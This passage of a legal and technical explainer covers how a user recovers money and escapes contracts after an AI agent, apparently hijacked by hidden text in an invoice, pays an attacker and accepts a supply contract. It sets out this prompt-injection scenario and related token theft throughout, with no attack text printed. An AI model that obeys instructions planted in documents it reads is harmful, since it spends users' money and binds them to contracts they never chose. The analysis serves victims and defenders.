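Few researchers have built rollback into agents. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) reviewed 435 works relevant to agents that keep information between tasks. Of these, 269 covered retrieving stored information and 200 covered writing it, but only 27 offered any way to roll back decisions that information had affected. None reported how often recovery from corruption succeeded or what resources it required. Ding and colleagues call these counts scoping estimates, but they searched specifically for work on rollback and control, so the low rollback count is unlikely to result from a failure to look.

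Most available tools restore things the agent's software controls. *AgentRewind* (2026) returns the agent's working context and environment together to an earlier checkpoint, and keeps notes on the failed attempt so that the agent can try something else. Rewinding the context alone can be dangerous, because an agent that no longer has a record of a payment may make it again. Waghmare and Sufi mention a tool, ACRFence, that records irreversible effects for this reason. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) describes a system that repairs an agent's memory by tracing which later steps relied on a false entry and rerunning those that have no other support. According to the paper, the system can't undo irreversible effects outside the agent.

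For actions in other systems, *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) applies the saga method. Developers declare how to undo each tool's action, and the software logs every step. After a failure, it runs the undo steps in reverse order without relying on the model to work them out. This only works if the service offers a way to undo the action and everything in the job should be undone. In the designer's case, someone would first have to separate the attacker's actions from the rest.

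Agents that work by clicking on a screen are poor at returning to an earlier state on their own. In one setting, *Lost in Recovery* (2026) measured an average recovery rate below 1 percent. TaskVM, a system described in *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026), keeps a history of completed actions and derives undo steps from it. It restored the earlier state in four of six trials, while two ordinary agents running the same model failed in all of theirs (three and five trials). Those agents had no restore command, so the comparison mainly shows the value of having one. Before a rollback, TaskVM also marks the effects it can't undo automatically, so the user doesn't mistake a partial recovery for a complete one.

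## Disputing payments and purchases the agent made

Rollback tools can't take money back from a stranger's account, so to recover any of the $8,580, the designer needs either a bank or card issuer to treat a payment as unauthorised or a recipient to return the money. The bank will probably first say that the payment was authorised because the designer gave the agent the credential.

### Does handing over the credential authorise the payment?

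Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a note by a US law firm, treats this argument as largely settled between users and banks. In Goodwin's view, users who hand their credentials to a third party, human or AI, are responsible for what follows unless the bank had notice of a revocation or broke its own security procedures. Applied to a single payment, the argument needs four premises:

1. The user gave the agent the credential.
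2. The agent made this payment.
3. Someone who lets another party use a credential is responsible even for payments that exceed the permission.
4. The bank had not yet heard that the permission was over.

The clearest support for the third premise is in Regulation E, the US federal rule on electronic payments from consumers' bank accounts, including debit card purchases. BankersOnline's *Part 1005* defines a transfer as unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiates it "without actual authority" and the consumer gets no benefit from it. The definition excludes transfers by anyone the consumer gave the access device to, unless the consumer has told the bank that this person's transfers are no longer authorised. The text published by the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, defines an access device as any "card, code, or other means of access" to the account, so an agent's token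 probably qualifies. The official commentary, CFPB's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, gives the example of a relative or colleague who goes beyond what the consumer allowed. Until the bank is notified, the consumer bears the whole loss from those transfers.

Goodwin imagines an agent that misreads an instruction and books a connecting flight that meets every condition the user set but leaves only an hour to clear customs and recheck the bags. All four premises hold in this case, so the user has to cancel the ticket or pursue the company behind the agent.

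If a thief copies the agent's token and pays from another machine, the second premise is false, because the user never gave the thief anything and the thief had no authority. The user's carelessness doesn't change this. Regulation E doesn't let a bank increase a consumer's liability for negligence, even if the consumer wrote the PIN on the card. The theft is hard to prove, though, because the bank's log may look the same as it would if the agent had made the request. The user would need to show that the transcript contains no such payment and ask the bank which device and network address the request came from.

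It is hard to say whether a payment made by a hijacked agent was unauthorised. A bank can argue that the user gave the card number to the operator, whose software then exceeded its authority, and that the reason doesn't matter. It can also argue that Regulation E generally doesn't protect consumers who are tricked into sending money themselves, so it would be odd to protect those whose software was tricked. The user can reply that the attacker chose the payee and the amount and merely used the agent to send the payment. The CFPB's commentary does treat a transfer as unauthorised if the person who initiated it obtained the access device through fraud or robbery, but an attacker who hijacks an agent with text planted in an invoice may never obtain the card number.

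Regulation E defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, which excludes software, so the exception for someone given the access device would not apply to the agent. But an unauthorised transfer must also be initiated by a person other than the consumer. If the agent is only a tool, the dispute still depends on whether the consumer or the attacker initiated the payment.

Courts had not yet applied the law of agency to autonomous AI systems when Davis Wright Tremaine wrote *The Next AI Frontier* in October 2025. Lande (2026), writing for another law firm, thinks agents could dramatically increase banks' liability under Regulation E. Goodwin's note seems right about agents that misread instructions, but it doesn't discuss hijacking, where the law is much less settled.

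| Premise | Agent misreads an instruction | Hidden text hijacks the agent | Thief uses a stolen token |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user gave the agent the credential | True | True | True, but the thief got it another way |
| The agent made the payment | True | Disputed, because the attacker chose it | False |
| The user is responsible for payments beyond the permission | True under Regulation E | Disputed | Irrelevant, because the thief had no permission |
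| The bank had no notice | True until the user contacts the bank | True until the user contacts the bank | Affects only the size of the loss |

The fourth premise is the only one the designer can change immediately. Cancelling the agent's permission with the operator at 14:10 didn't notify the bank, and the last access token worked until 15:05, so a debit at 14:40 could still go through. If the designer had called the bank at 14:15 to withdraw the agent's authority, that debit would count as unauthorised even if the agent had simply made a mistake. The designer should therefore call every bank and card issuer on Wednesday afternoon, identify the agent and ask for new card numbers.

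### Debit cards and the two-day limit

If a debit payment is unauthorised, Regulation E limits the consumer's loss according to how quickly they report it. The limit is $50 for someone who reports a lost or stolen access device within two business days of learning about it. After that, the maximum is:

loss = min($500, min($50, A) + B)

A is the total of unauthorised transfers up to the end of the second business day. B is the total from then until the consumer notifies the bank, counting only transfers the bank can show earlier notice would have prevented. Suppose a thief takes $480 before the deadline and $200 after it. The consumer loses at most $50 + $200 = $250. If the later amount is $700, the formula gives $750, so the $500 limit applies.

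The day of discovery doesn't count, so the designer, who noticed on Wednesday, has until the end of Friday. A second deadline falls 60 days after the bank sends the statement showing the payment. If the bank sends it on 1 June, the customer has until 31 July to report the payment. A customer who misses this deadline can face unlimited liability for later transfers that a timely report would have prevented.

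The bank normally has ten business days to investigate. It can take up to 45 days, or 90 for debit card purchases, if it provisionally returns the money within those ten business days. It may ask a customer who disputes a payment by phone to confirm the dispute in writing. If the confirmation doesn't arrive within ten business days, the bank doesn't have to return the money provisionally. In a lawsuit over a transfer the customer says was unauthorised, the bank must prove that the customer authorised it. The customer still has to supply enough detail for the bank to find the payment and understand the complaint.

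These rules apply only to accounts set up mainly for personal, family or household purposes. They cover the designer's $480 debit purchase but not the $6,200 transfer from the business account.

### Credit cards and apparent authority

Regulation Z, the federal rule on consumer credit, treats the use of a card as authorised if the person using it had "actual, implied, or apparent authority". Apparent authority arises when the cardholder's own conduct makes it reasonable for others to believe that someone may use the card. Goodwin thinks apparent authority arguably covers an agent that exceeds its instructions. A shop that has filled several genuine orders from the same agent has some reason to believe the next one is genuine too.

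A cardholder can create apparent authority by paying the bill. In *DBI Architects v. American Express* (2004), an employee charged more than $130,000 of personal spending to a company card over about ten months, while the company kept paying the statements. A US appeals court held that these payments eventually created apparent authority for later charges. A user who pays card statements without ever reading them runs a similar risk with an agent's purchases.

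The official commentary on Regulation Z is more helpful than the one on Regulation E to a user whose agent was hijacked. It treats a transaction as unauthorised if someone obtained the card through fraud or robbery, or "otherwise initiated the transaction" that way. An attacker who places an order through hidden text fits the second description better. But the commentary also makes cardholders liable when a person they gave the card to exceeds the authority given, so the issuer could still argue that the user is liable.

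A cardholder's maximum legal liability for unauthorised use is $50. It is zero for an online order made with just the card number, expiry date and security code, because the issuer hasn't provided a way to identify the person using the card. The card networks' "zero liability" policies also cover most consumer cards, including debit cards, but only for unauthorised transactions, so they don't settle whether an agent's purchase counts as unauthorised.

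To dispute a charge as a billing error, the cardholder must write to the issuer's address for such disputes so that the letter arrives within 60 days of the first statement showing the charge. A phone call can stop the card but doesn't meet this requirement. The issuer must acknowledge the letter within 30 days and resolve the dispute within two billing cycles, and no later than 90 days. Meanwhile, the cardholder can withhold the disputed amount.

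Under Regulation Z, credit cardholders can also dispute a charge for goods they didn't accept or that the shop didn't deliver as agreed, regardless of the agent's authority. Regulation E has no equivalent for debit cards, although network rules often allow such disputes. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), a report on a banking conference, also notes that credit and debit cards give shoppers different grounds for dispute. The Regulation Z ground suits a wrong or missing delivery better than the designer's $900 order, which the shop may have sent exactly as the attacker asked. It is also hard to reconcile with a claim that the designer never ordered anything, so the designer should first argue that the agent lacked authority to make the purchase.

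### Transfers from a business account

Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every US state has adopted in substantially the same form, governs the business transfer. It lets a bank and its customer agree on a security procedure, such as a password plus a code sent to a phone. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the customer generally bears the loss even if nobody authorised the payment.

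The customer can avoid the loss by proving that the payment didn't come from anyone who was entrusted with its payments, gained access through its systems, or obtained the security information from a source it controlled. Whether the customer was at fault makes no difference. The designer would probably bear the loss if the payment resulted from hidden text in the agent's input or from a token stolen from the designer's computer. If a thief took the token from the operator's servers, the designer could argue that this wasn't a source they controlled, but the bank could answer that the designer had entrusted the operator with payments.

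Two cases about older malware show that a court may examine the bank's security procedure and whether the customer declined a safeguard. In *Patco v. People's United Bank* (2012), thieves sent about $589,000 from a construction company's account, of which the bank blocked or recovered about $243,000. The bank had asked security questions for every payment above $1, which gave malware frequent chances to record the answers. Its software also flagged the thefts as high risk, but nobody acted on the warnings. The appeals court held that the bank's security procedure was not commercially reasonable. In *Choice Escrow v. BancorpSouth* (2014), the bank won against a customer that had lost $440,000 to thieves after declining the bank's offer to require two people to approve each payment.

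An agent can undermine such a safeguard if it holds both people's credentials or can read the codes the bank sends. A written instruction to the bank is safer. Under Article 4A, the bank must prove that it followed any written instruction from the customer limiting which payments it may accept, provided the instruction arrived in time to act on and doesn't conflict with their agreement. Instructions given only to the agent don't provide this protection. If the designer had told the bank in writing to pay only saved payees, the bank would have to explain why it sent $6,200 to a new account.

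The time limits are longer than those for consumers. A customer can forfeit interest on the refund by not reporting an unauthorised payment within a reasonable time, which is at most 90 days after the bank's notice of the payment. After one year, the customer can no longer object to the payment. Meeting these deadlines doesn't help much if the recipient has emptied the account. The designer's bank can ask the receiving bank to return the money, and this is more likely to work on Wednesday afternoon, about 26 hours after the transfer, than the following week.

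### Refunds in the EU and the UK

Under the EU's current Payment Services Directive, as set out in Better Regulation's *Article 64 Consent and withdrawal of consent*, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with the bank. The directive has no general exception like Regulation E's for payments made by someone to whom the payer gave the access device, so anyone arguing that the payer authorised a payment by giving the agent credentials must also show that the payer's consent covered that payment.

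The bank has to prove that it authenticated the payment, recorded it correctly and had no technical fault. Its record that someone used the card or login isn't necessarily enough to prove that the payer authorised the payment. The bank must refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, unless it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by the payer and reports them to the authorities. If someone misused a lost or stolen payment instrument, the payer is liable for at most €50 of the losses that occurred before they notified the bank. Payers who acted fraudulently or with gross negligence are liable for the whole loss, so a bank might argue that giving a banking password to an agent was grossly negligent. The payer generally loses nothing if the bank didn't require strong customer authentication, a check that combines two kinds of proof, such as a password and a phone.

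The payer has to report an unauthorised payment without undue delay, and no later than 13 months after it left the account. In August 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held in *Veracash* (C-665/23) that a payer who knows about the payment and delays reporting it can lose the refund even within the 13 months. If the payment instrument was lost, stolen or misappropriated, the payer loses the refund only if the delay was deliberate or grossly negligent.

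Payers can also get a refund for some payments they did authorise. Better Regulation's *Article 76 Refunds for payment transactions initiated by or through a payee* sets two conditions: the authorisation didn't specify the exact amount, and the amount was higher than the payer could reasonably have expected. The payer has eight weeks to request the refund. This right might help someone whose agent gave a hotel a card number for unspecified extras, but not the designer, whose agent approved exact prices.

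Businesses can agree with their banks to drop some of these protections, including the bank's burden of proof and the 13-month limit. Some countries treat very small firms as consumers, so a designer in the EU would need to check both national law and the account agreement.

The UK kept rules based on the directive. RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a commentary from a security think tank, describes almost the same case as the designer's. A very small business lets an agent pay routine invoices under £1,000, and hidden text in one invoice instructs the agent to use a fraudster's bank details. The bank can argue that the business consented in advance, and the business can answer that permission to settle invoices doesn't cover paying an account an attacker inserted. RUSI points out that authority to pay existing suppliers at verified account numbers is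 much narrower than discretion to choose recipients, and that the rules don't make clear which one a customer grants.

The UK also requires banks to reimburse many scam victims who authorised the transfer, including very small businesses. But the definition refers to a fraudster who manages to "manipulate, deceive or persuade a consumer", and RUSI finds no clear answer on whether deceiving the consumer's software counts. It would be strange if the designer could recover the money after being fooled personally but not after the agent was fooled. *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026), by the UK law firm Ashfords, attributes the difficulty to consent. An agent turns a one-off instruction into a continuing one, and an agent with genuine authority can then make a payment nobody authorised.

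### What the new EU regulation would change

The EU is replacing much of the directive with a Payment Services Regulation. The Council, which represents the member states, adopted its position on 29 October by 27 votes to none, according to *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026). Parliament still has to approve the text. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that the reform takes effect 20 days after publication. A 21-month transition would follow, so banks probably won't have to comply before the second half of 2028.

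The agreed text in the Council of the European Union's *Confirmation of the final compromise text with a view to agreement* (2026) would require banks to show customers a dashboard of the payment initiation services they have given continuing consent to. These services are regulated firms that start payments from someone's bank account. Customers could withdraw a consent on the dashboard, and the bank would keep a record of it for two years. The firms may not change the amount or the payee. This rule would not necessarily prevent the designer's loss, because a hijacked agent could supply the false account number from the start and the firm would pass it on unchanged.

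The Council's position would also make it harder for agents to buy things without the user's confirmation. Shops can sometimes charge a card without strong authentication when they start the payment themselves, as with a subscription (a merchant-initiated transaction, or MIT). *An agent's purchase is not an MIT* (Berryman, 2026) explains that, under the Council's position, an agent's purchase doesn't qualify for this exception if the customer asked for it, though a payment under a standing permission given to the shop itself still could. Confirmation would help against hijacking if the user sees the real shop and price, but carelessly approving a purchase would give the bank better evidence of consent.

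Even that evidence might not be enough. In *The monitoring you have to prove*, Berryman (2026) reads Article 83 of the compromise text as requiring a refund when a card issuer can't show the customer that its fraud monitoring ran. A completed confirmation shows only that the customer answered it. Under such a rule, the designer should ask the issuer both whether someone entered the right code and what its system checked before approving the order.

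### How a chargeback moves the loss to the shop

Refund law determines whether the cardholder gets the money back. The card networks' rules then determine whether the issuer can pass the loss on to the shop, through a chargeback:

1. The cardholder disputes the payment, and the issuer credits the account, sometimes provisionally.
2. The issuer sends a chargeback through the network, with a code for the reason, such as fraud in an online purchase.
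3. The shop's bank, called the acquirer, takes the money from the shop and usually charges a fee.
4. The shop accepts the loss or submits evidence, typically within 20 to 45 days.
5. If the issuer rejects the evidence, either side can take the dispute further, and the network makes the final decision.

Issuers generally have 120 days to start a fraud chargeback under Visa's and Mastercard's rules. The cardholder's legal rights are separate from those rules, so if the law treats a payment as unauthorised, the issuer can't charge the cardholder again just because the shop won the chargeback.

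The shop can submit the order, proof of delivery, messages from the customer, and records of the login, device and network address. It can also show that the customer passed 3-D Secure, the card networks' system for confirming online purchases, which usually makes the issuer bear a fraud loss. For online fraud disputes, Visa also accepts evidence that the purchase matches two earlier undisputed purchases on the same card, made 120 to 365 days before the dispute. The device or network address must match, along with at least one other detail, such as the customer's login or delivery address.

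This test works badly for agents. An agent that runs on its operator's servers may use the same login and network address for every order, even after an attacker hijacks it. If the designer's agent had bought from the same shop twice last winter, the shop could satisfy the test even though the attacker chose the latest order. The matching details would show that the same agent placed all three orders, but not that the designer wanted the last one.

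Network rules usually hold the shop responsible for disputed online purchases made without 3-D Secure, on the grounds that it could have asked for confirmation. They do so even if the shop sent the goods in good faith and the order had the right card number, came from a known customer and may have passed every fraud check. That reasoning is sound for ordinary card theft. With a hijacked agent, however, the shop can't see the invoice that misled the agent, whereas the operator could at least have examined the agent's input. This is a good reason to move the loss from the shop to the operator, but not to leave it with the cardholder. A New York enforcement attorney at the conference that PYMNTS covered argued that AI providers should bear losses when their software exceeds its instructions.

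Shops also worry about customers who blame the agent for a purchase they now regret. Goodwin expects some customers to claim they never accepted the goods when they simply dislike what the agent chose. Large shops can use contracts to pass the risk to the company that runs the agent, but small ones rarely have the bargaining power. A shop with too many chargebacks may face penalties or lose its ability to take cards. Davis Wright Tremaine therefore expects that shops without reliable proof of authorisation will block agents. Payments Dive quotes JPMorgan's head of merchant services, Mike Lozanoff, as saying that the rules on agents' mistakes "are not fully formed yet".

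### Signed records of what the user wanted

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is designed to give banks and shops better evidence. As Davis Wright Tremaine describes it, an "Intent Mandate" is a signed record of the user's instructions, such as a price limit, a preferred shop and whether the purchase must be refundable. A "Cart Mandate" confirms the particular purchase, either with the user's express approval or by the agent acting within those instructions. Anyone investigating a dispute can compare the two.

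Comparing a purchase with the signed mandate is most useful when the mandate's limits are narrow. Suppose the designer signs a mandate that lets the agent buy office supplies for up to $500 from any shop. Hidden text sends the agent to the attacker's shop, where it spends $480 on supplies that never arrive. The purchase is within the mandate, so the signed record supports the shop's claim that the designer authorised it, and the designer has to dispute the missing delivery instead. If the mandate had named one trusted shop, the record would support the designer's claim that the purchase was unauthorised. Approving the cart directly protects the designer better, provided the screen shows the shop's own details and not a summary written by the hijacked agent.

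Visa and Mastercard are building ways to identify agents. Visa's Trusted Agent Framework gives agents credentials that banks can check during a payment, and Mastercard's Agent Tokens link a specific agent to a customer's account and instructions. Goodwin reports that Visa requires companies offering agent payments to register, verify the user's instruction, enforce limits that match it and keep records. These measures should make a copied card number less useful to a thief on another machine, but a hijacked agent still has valid credentials because it is still the registered agent.

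American Express is the only one of the four to promise compensation for agents' mistakes. Its April announcement covered erroneous purchases by agents registered with the company (Fortune, 2026). Gebb, an American Express executive, said the company would back both the cardholder and the shop when the agent made the error and neither of them did (Digital Commerce 360, 2026).

The conditions in American Express' *The next generation of commerce* are narrower. The protection covers certain US credit cards and is due to start "in the future". The agent must be registered and must send American Express the purchase instruction the cardholder confirmed. The purchase must differ from that instruction, and the cardholder must first try to return the goods where possible. The company may reject claims based on subjective instructions, such as a request for the "best" hotel. Eligible customers would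 get back the full price and other reasonable charges caused by the error.

| Programme | What it adds | Does it cover a hijacked agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Google's AP2 | A signed record of the instruction and purchase | No refund. The record helps the user if the purchase broke the stated limits, but can hurt if it didn't |
| Visa's agent programme | Registered agents, spending controls and records | No specific refund promise. The ordinary dispute rules apply |
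| Mastercard's agent programme | A payment token tied to one agent and its instructions | No specific refund promise. The ordinary dispute rules apply |
| American Express's purchase protection | Compensation for a registered agent's error | The published terms don't mention hijacking. They might cover a purchase that departs from the confirmed instruction |

As worded, the American Express promise could cover a hijacked purchase, because it defines an error by its result rather than its cause. American Express could still argue that an attacker's fraud isn't an "agent error". The promise would be more useful if the full terms settled this, since a customer may not know by the claim deadline whether the agent made a mistake or was hijacked.

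### The designer's four payments

In this example, the designer is in the US, both personal cards are for household use, and the attacker had the goods sent to another address. None of the new agent programmes applies. The amounts below exclude anything the designer might later recover from the operator.

| Payment | Main rule | Deadline | Likely loss | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debit purchase, $480 | Regulation E | End of Friday for the lowest limit, and 60 days after the statement | $0 to $50 if the bank treats the attacker as the initiator, or $480 if it relies on the permission given to the agent | The invoice, the transcript, the delivery address and the time of notice to the bank |
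| Credit card purchase, $900 | Regulation Z | A letter that arrives within 60 days of the first statement | Probably nothing if the issuer accepts the claim, or $900 if it finds apparent authority | The same records, plus the agent's earlier orders from that shop and proof that the designer received nothing |
| Business transfer, $6,200 | Article 4A | Immediately for a recall, 90 days to protect interest, and one year to object | Probably $6,200, less whatever the receiving bank returns | The account agreement, any written payment limits, and the bank's record of its security checks |
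| Stablecoin transfer, $1,000 | No general refund rule for a wallet the designer controls | Immediately, before the coins move again | Probably $1,000 | The transaction ID, both wallet addresses, the transcript and a police report |

If the bank rejects the claim for the debit purchase, the designer should ask for the specific reason. If the bank relies on the exception for payments made by someone the customer gave the access device to, the designer can answer that the attacker initiated the payment and never had permission. The invoice and delivery address support that answer better than the agent's later explanation. The designer should disclose the agent's role from the start, because describing the case as an ordinary stolen card could damage the claim once the bank sees the logs.

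The wording of the credit card rules is more favorable to the designer, but earlier orders could strengthen the issuer's argument about apparent authority. That argument would be weaker if the disputed order was for unusual goods sent to a new address. The designer should also ask the shop to stop the delivery, since stopping the goods before they leave the warehouse can avoid a dispute.

For the business transfer, proving fraud may not be enough. The designer has to find a failure in the bank's procedure, such as skipping a phone check or allowing a payment above an agreed limit. The request to recall the money shouldn't wait for that search. A mismatch between the supplier's name on the payment and the attacker's account number may help the bank trace what happened, but Article 4A often lets the receiving bank rely on the number alone if it didn't know about the mismatch.

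No card issuer can reverse the stablecoin payment, and the transfer itself is final. In January 2025 the CFPB proposed applying Regulation E to some consumer stablecoin accounts, but it withdrew the proposal that May. Even the proposed rule would have been hard to apply to a wallet with no bank or other company behind it. The designer can ask the stablecoin's issuer to freeze the coins, but the issuer may require a court order or a police request. An EU designer would face similar difficulties under the new regulation, which the law firm Linklaters says will apply to only some payments in one type of crypto-asset. Another law firm, Freshfields, says payment and crypto law overlap on e-money tokens, which can count as both crypto-assets and money.

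If both card disputes succeed without any charge to the designer and nobody returns the other two payments, the loss is:

$6,200 + $1,000 = $7,200

If both card disputes fail as well, the designer loses the full $8,580. Recovering most of the money therefore depends on how quickly the banks act on the transfer and on the terms of the business account agreement. The card purchases have the strongest legal protection, but they account for much less of the money.

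## Disputing contracts the agent made

No bank or card issuer can reverse the supply contract. The supplier has an acceptance from the designer's own email address and expects a year of orders. Suppose the contract is for 100 units a month at $12 each:

12 × 100 × $12 = $14,400

That is more than the four payments together. The designer can argue that the acceptance wasn't legally theirs, or that the law lets them cancel the contract because of how it was made. Both arguments depend heavily on what the supplier knew and when.

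### When a program's act counts as its user's

In the US, the starting point is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model statute. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*, 49 of the 50 states have adopted it, and Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* identifies New York as the exception. The UETA calls a program that acts without a person's review an "electronic agent", but by that its drafters meant a tool.

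Under section 14, which the Maine Legislature enacted as *Automated transaction*, two such programs can form a contract even if nobody knew about it or read the terms. A program and a person can also form one, for example if the person freely does something that they know, or have reason to know, will make the program complete the deal. The designer therefore can't escape the contract merely because no human read the supplier's terms. According to the drafters, the intention a contract needs comes from how people program and use the machine.

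Whether the designer is a party to the contract depends on section 9, under which an electronic record or signature is attributable to a person if it was that person's act. Anyone can prove this in any way, including by showing that a security procedure worked. The legal effect of the record or signature depends on the circumstances at the time and any agreement between the parties.

The drafters' comments to the UETA treat the acts of a person's software as the person's own, such as when a computer orders goods because stock data falls within set limits. The person can still try to prove fraud, forgery or another reason why the record shouldn't bind them. The supplier can therefore cite the designer's address and login, and the designer can respond with the poisoned invoice and the transcript. Unlike the victim of a stolen token, the designer can't deny that their own software sent the acceptance.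 The UETA doesn't settle who should win when the software was following an attacker's instructions.

New York has its own law on electronic signatures, and the federal E-SIGN Act also applies there. E-SIGN protects contracts made through electronic agents only if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound", so the question is still whether a compromised agent's action can be attributed to that person.

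### The UNCITRAL model law

The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. It has no force until a country enacts it. Article 7 attributes an automated system's action according to the procedure the parties have agreed on. If they have not agreed on one, it attributes the action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. An unexpected result does not by itself prevent attribution.

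In the guide published with the law, UNCITRAL (2025) explains that the user is the person with the strongest link to the action. Relevant factors include who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and the action, who benefited, the purpose of the contract, and the usual practice in the trade or between the parties. These factors conflict for the designer's contract because the designer deployed the agent but the attacker controlled this action.

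Article 8, which countries can leave out, offers a way to escape. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the supplier can't rely on the acceptance if two conditions hold:

1. The designer could not reasonably have expected the action.
2. The supplier knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the designer didn't expect it.

The guide applies Article 8 to programming errors, transmission errors and interference by third parties. This suggests that a hijacked agent's acceptance would normally still count as the designer's under Article 7, with Article 8 as the remedy. That remedy would not work against an innocent supplier who received an ordinary acceptance at an ordinary price, because the second condition would not be met.

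The supplier could also argue that the first condition isn't met, since people who use agents know that attackers can hijack them. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues similarly that users can't escape liability for harm by pointing to an agent's unpredictability, because it is part of the foreseeable risk. That reasoning is too broad for Article 8. If a general awareness of hijacking were enough to defeat the condition, the article would rarely help with third-party interference, which the guide expressly includes. It makes more sense to ask whether the designer could have expected this kind of contract on these terms.

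The model law doesn't say who has to prove either condition, so that depends on national law. UNCITRAL (2026) is consolidating the model law with its older texts on electronic commerce. Businesses can also settle these points by contract. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) offers draft terms for this, but the European Law Institute had not approved the May version.

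### Authority and ratification

Agency law decides when one person can bind another, and it has long dealt with employees who exceed their instructions. It gives the supplier three ways to hold the designer to the contract:

| Basis | What it requires | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Actual authority | The user's words or conduct gave the agent good reason to think the user wanted this act | The user withdrew the permission, or never gave it |
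| Apparent authority | The counterparty reasonably believed the agent had authority, because of something the user said or did | The counterparty knew, or had reason to know, that the agent had no authority |
| Ratification | The user learned the material facts and then accepted the act, in words or by conduct | The counterparty withdrew first, or circumstances changed so much that binding it would be unfair |

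The agent had no actual authority to accept the contract, because the instruction came from the attacker's invoice. Authority is less clear when an agent overreaches while following a genuine request. If the designer had asked the agent to "sort out materials for next year", it might be reasonable to read that as covering a twelve-month contract.

As under the credit card rules, apparent authority has to come from the user's own conduct, so an agent can't create it by saying it has permission. If the designer had let the agent place five orders with this supplier and paid for them all, the supplier would have good reason to trust a sixth, although it might still need to phone the designer before accepting a year's commitment. A supplier that had never dealt with the designer would have much less reason to trust the agent's order.

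An agent can still have apparent authority after the user revokes its permission. When the designer withdrew permission at 14:10 on Wednesday, only the authorisation server recorded it. A supplier that had already received five legitimate orders from the agent couldn't see that record and had no reason to doubt the agent's authority. The law protects such a supplier because the user created the appearance of authority and can correct it with a message, whereas the supplier can't inspect the user's private arrangements.

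The designer should therefore tell every supplier the agent regularly ordered from that the agent no longer has authority, even if none of its orders look suspicious. Under section 15 of the UETA, a message normally counts as received once it enters the system the supplier uses for such mail, in a form that system can process, even if nobody has opened it. An automatic acknowledgement proves that a message arrived but not what it contained, so a reply that quotes the notice is better evidence.

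Ratification can make the designer liable even if neither kind of authority existed. Suppose the first 100 units arrive and the designer, who now knows about the attack, uses 30 of them for a client because the price is good. That can ratify the contract, which then binds the designer as if they had authorised it from the start. They can't ratify only the useful part, so keeping the first month's goods on the contract's terms could commit them to the other eleven months. Using the goods before learning of the attack would not ratify the contract, because the designer wouldn't have known the material facts, but they might still have to pay for what they used.

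A designer who wants to get out of the contract should stop any automatic payment and either refuse deliveries or set them aside and offer to return them. Negotiating a lower price without first disputing the contract is risky, because it can look like acceptance of its other terms.

### Does agency law apply to software?

The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of US law that courts often follow, says computer programs are instruments of the people who use them and can't be agents in the legal sense. UNCITRAL likewise calls automated systems tools with no will of their own, although its model law leaves agency law in place. Courts have also been unwilling to treat software as responsible for itself. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), cited in *Law at the Speed of AI*, a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

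Others think the older rules can be adapted. Stanford Law School's research project *Agentic GenAI Transaction Systems* starts from the hypothesis that existing law on electronic agents can handle many of the problems. It calls the person an AI system acts for the "user-principal", a term borrowed from agency law. The law could also treat the company behind the software as the agent. In *Mobley v Workday* (2024), a US court allowed a claim that a supplier of AI hiring software had acted as the employers' agent.

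The choice between treating software as a tool and treating it as an agent matters because users can be worse off if it is only a tool. Someone whose machine sends an order can't easily argue that the machine lacked authority. Under agency law, the designer can make that argument and win if the supplier had no good reason to believe the agent had authority. A court that rejects agency law for software could still reach similar results by considering all the circumstances under section 9 of the UETA. The law on sales of goods also provides a close substitute for ratification, since the conduct of both sides can show that they have a contract.

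If the supplier thought the designer had written the email personally, it held no belief about an agent's authority, so it would have to argue instead that the designer was responsible for emails sent from their own address.

### Mistake, deception and the error rule

Even if the acceptance counts as the designer's, the law may let the designer cancel the contract. Under the general US rule on one-sided mistakes, a party seeking to cancel has to show that it was wrong about a basic assumption, that the mistake made the deal materially worse for it, and that it didn't bear the risk of that mistake. It also has to show either that enforcing the contract would be unconscionable or that the other side caused the mistake or had reason to know of it. The supplier would argue that people who let an agent act unsupervised accept the risk of its errors.

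The rule on deception by an outsider may suit a hijacking better. In the US, someone tricked into a contract by a third party can generally cancel it, unless the other side, in good faith and without reason to know of the trick, has already given something of value or materially relied on the contract. It is uncertain whether this rule covers someone whose software was tricked. If it does, the designer could cancel the contract if a warning reaches the supplier before it buys materials.

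Section 10 of the UETA has its own error rule, which appears in state law as the Massachusetts Legislature's *Change or error during transmission of electronic record*. It covers changes and errors that occur in a transmission between the parties, and provides two ways to cancel:

- The parties agreed on a security procedure to detect errors, one side followed it, and the other would have caught the error if it had done the same. The side that followed it can cancel.
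- An individual made an error while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, which gave no chance to prevent or correct it. The individual can cancel after promptly reporting the error and returning or destroying what they received, as instructed, provided they haven't benefited from it.

Neither the rule on transmission errors nor the right of individuals to cancel fits the designer well. A hijacked agent's acceptance may reach the supplier exactly as sent, so it is doubtful that any error occurred in transmission. The right to cancel protects people who deal with another party's software, not people whose own software goes wrong. The drafters' comments class a tool's error as a system error and leave it to the general law of mistake, which weighs against any argument by the designer that it is the user's own error.

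The second right could help a supplier who is an individual. If she typed $1.20 instead of $12 and the designer's agent accepted without asking her to confirm, she could cancel. The parties can't remove this right by contract, so anyone who lets an agent make contracts has good reason to include a confirmation step.

### Quoine v B2C2

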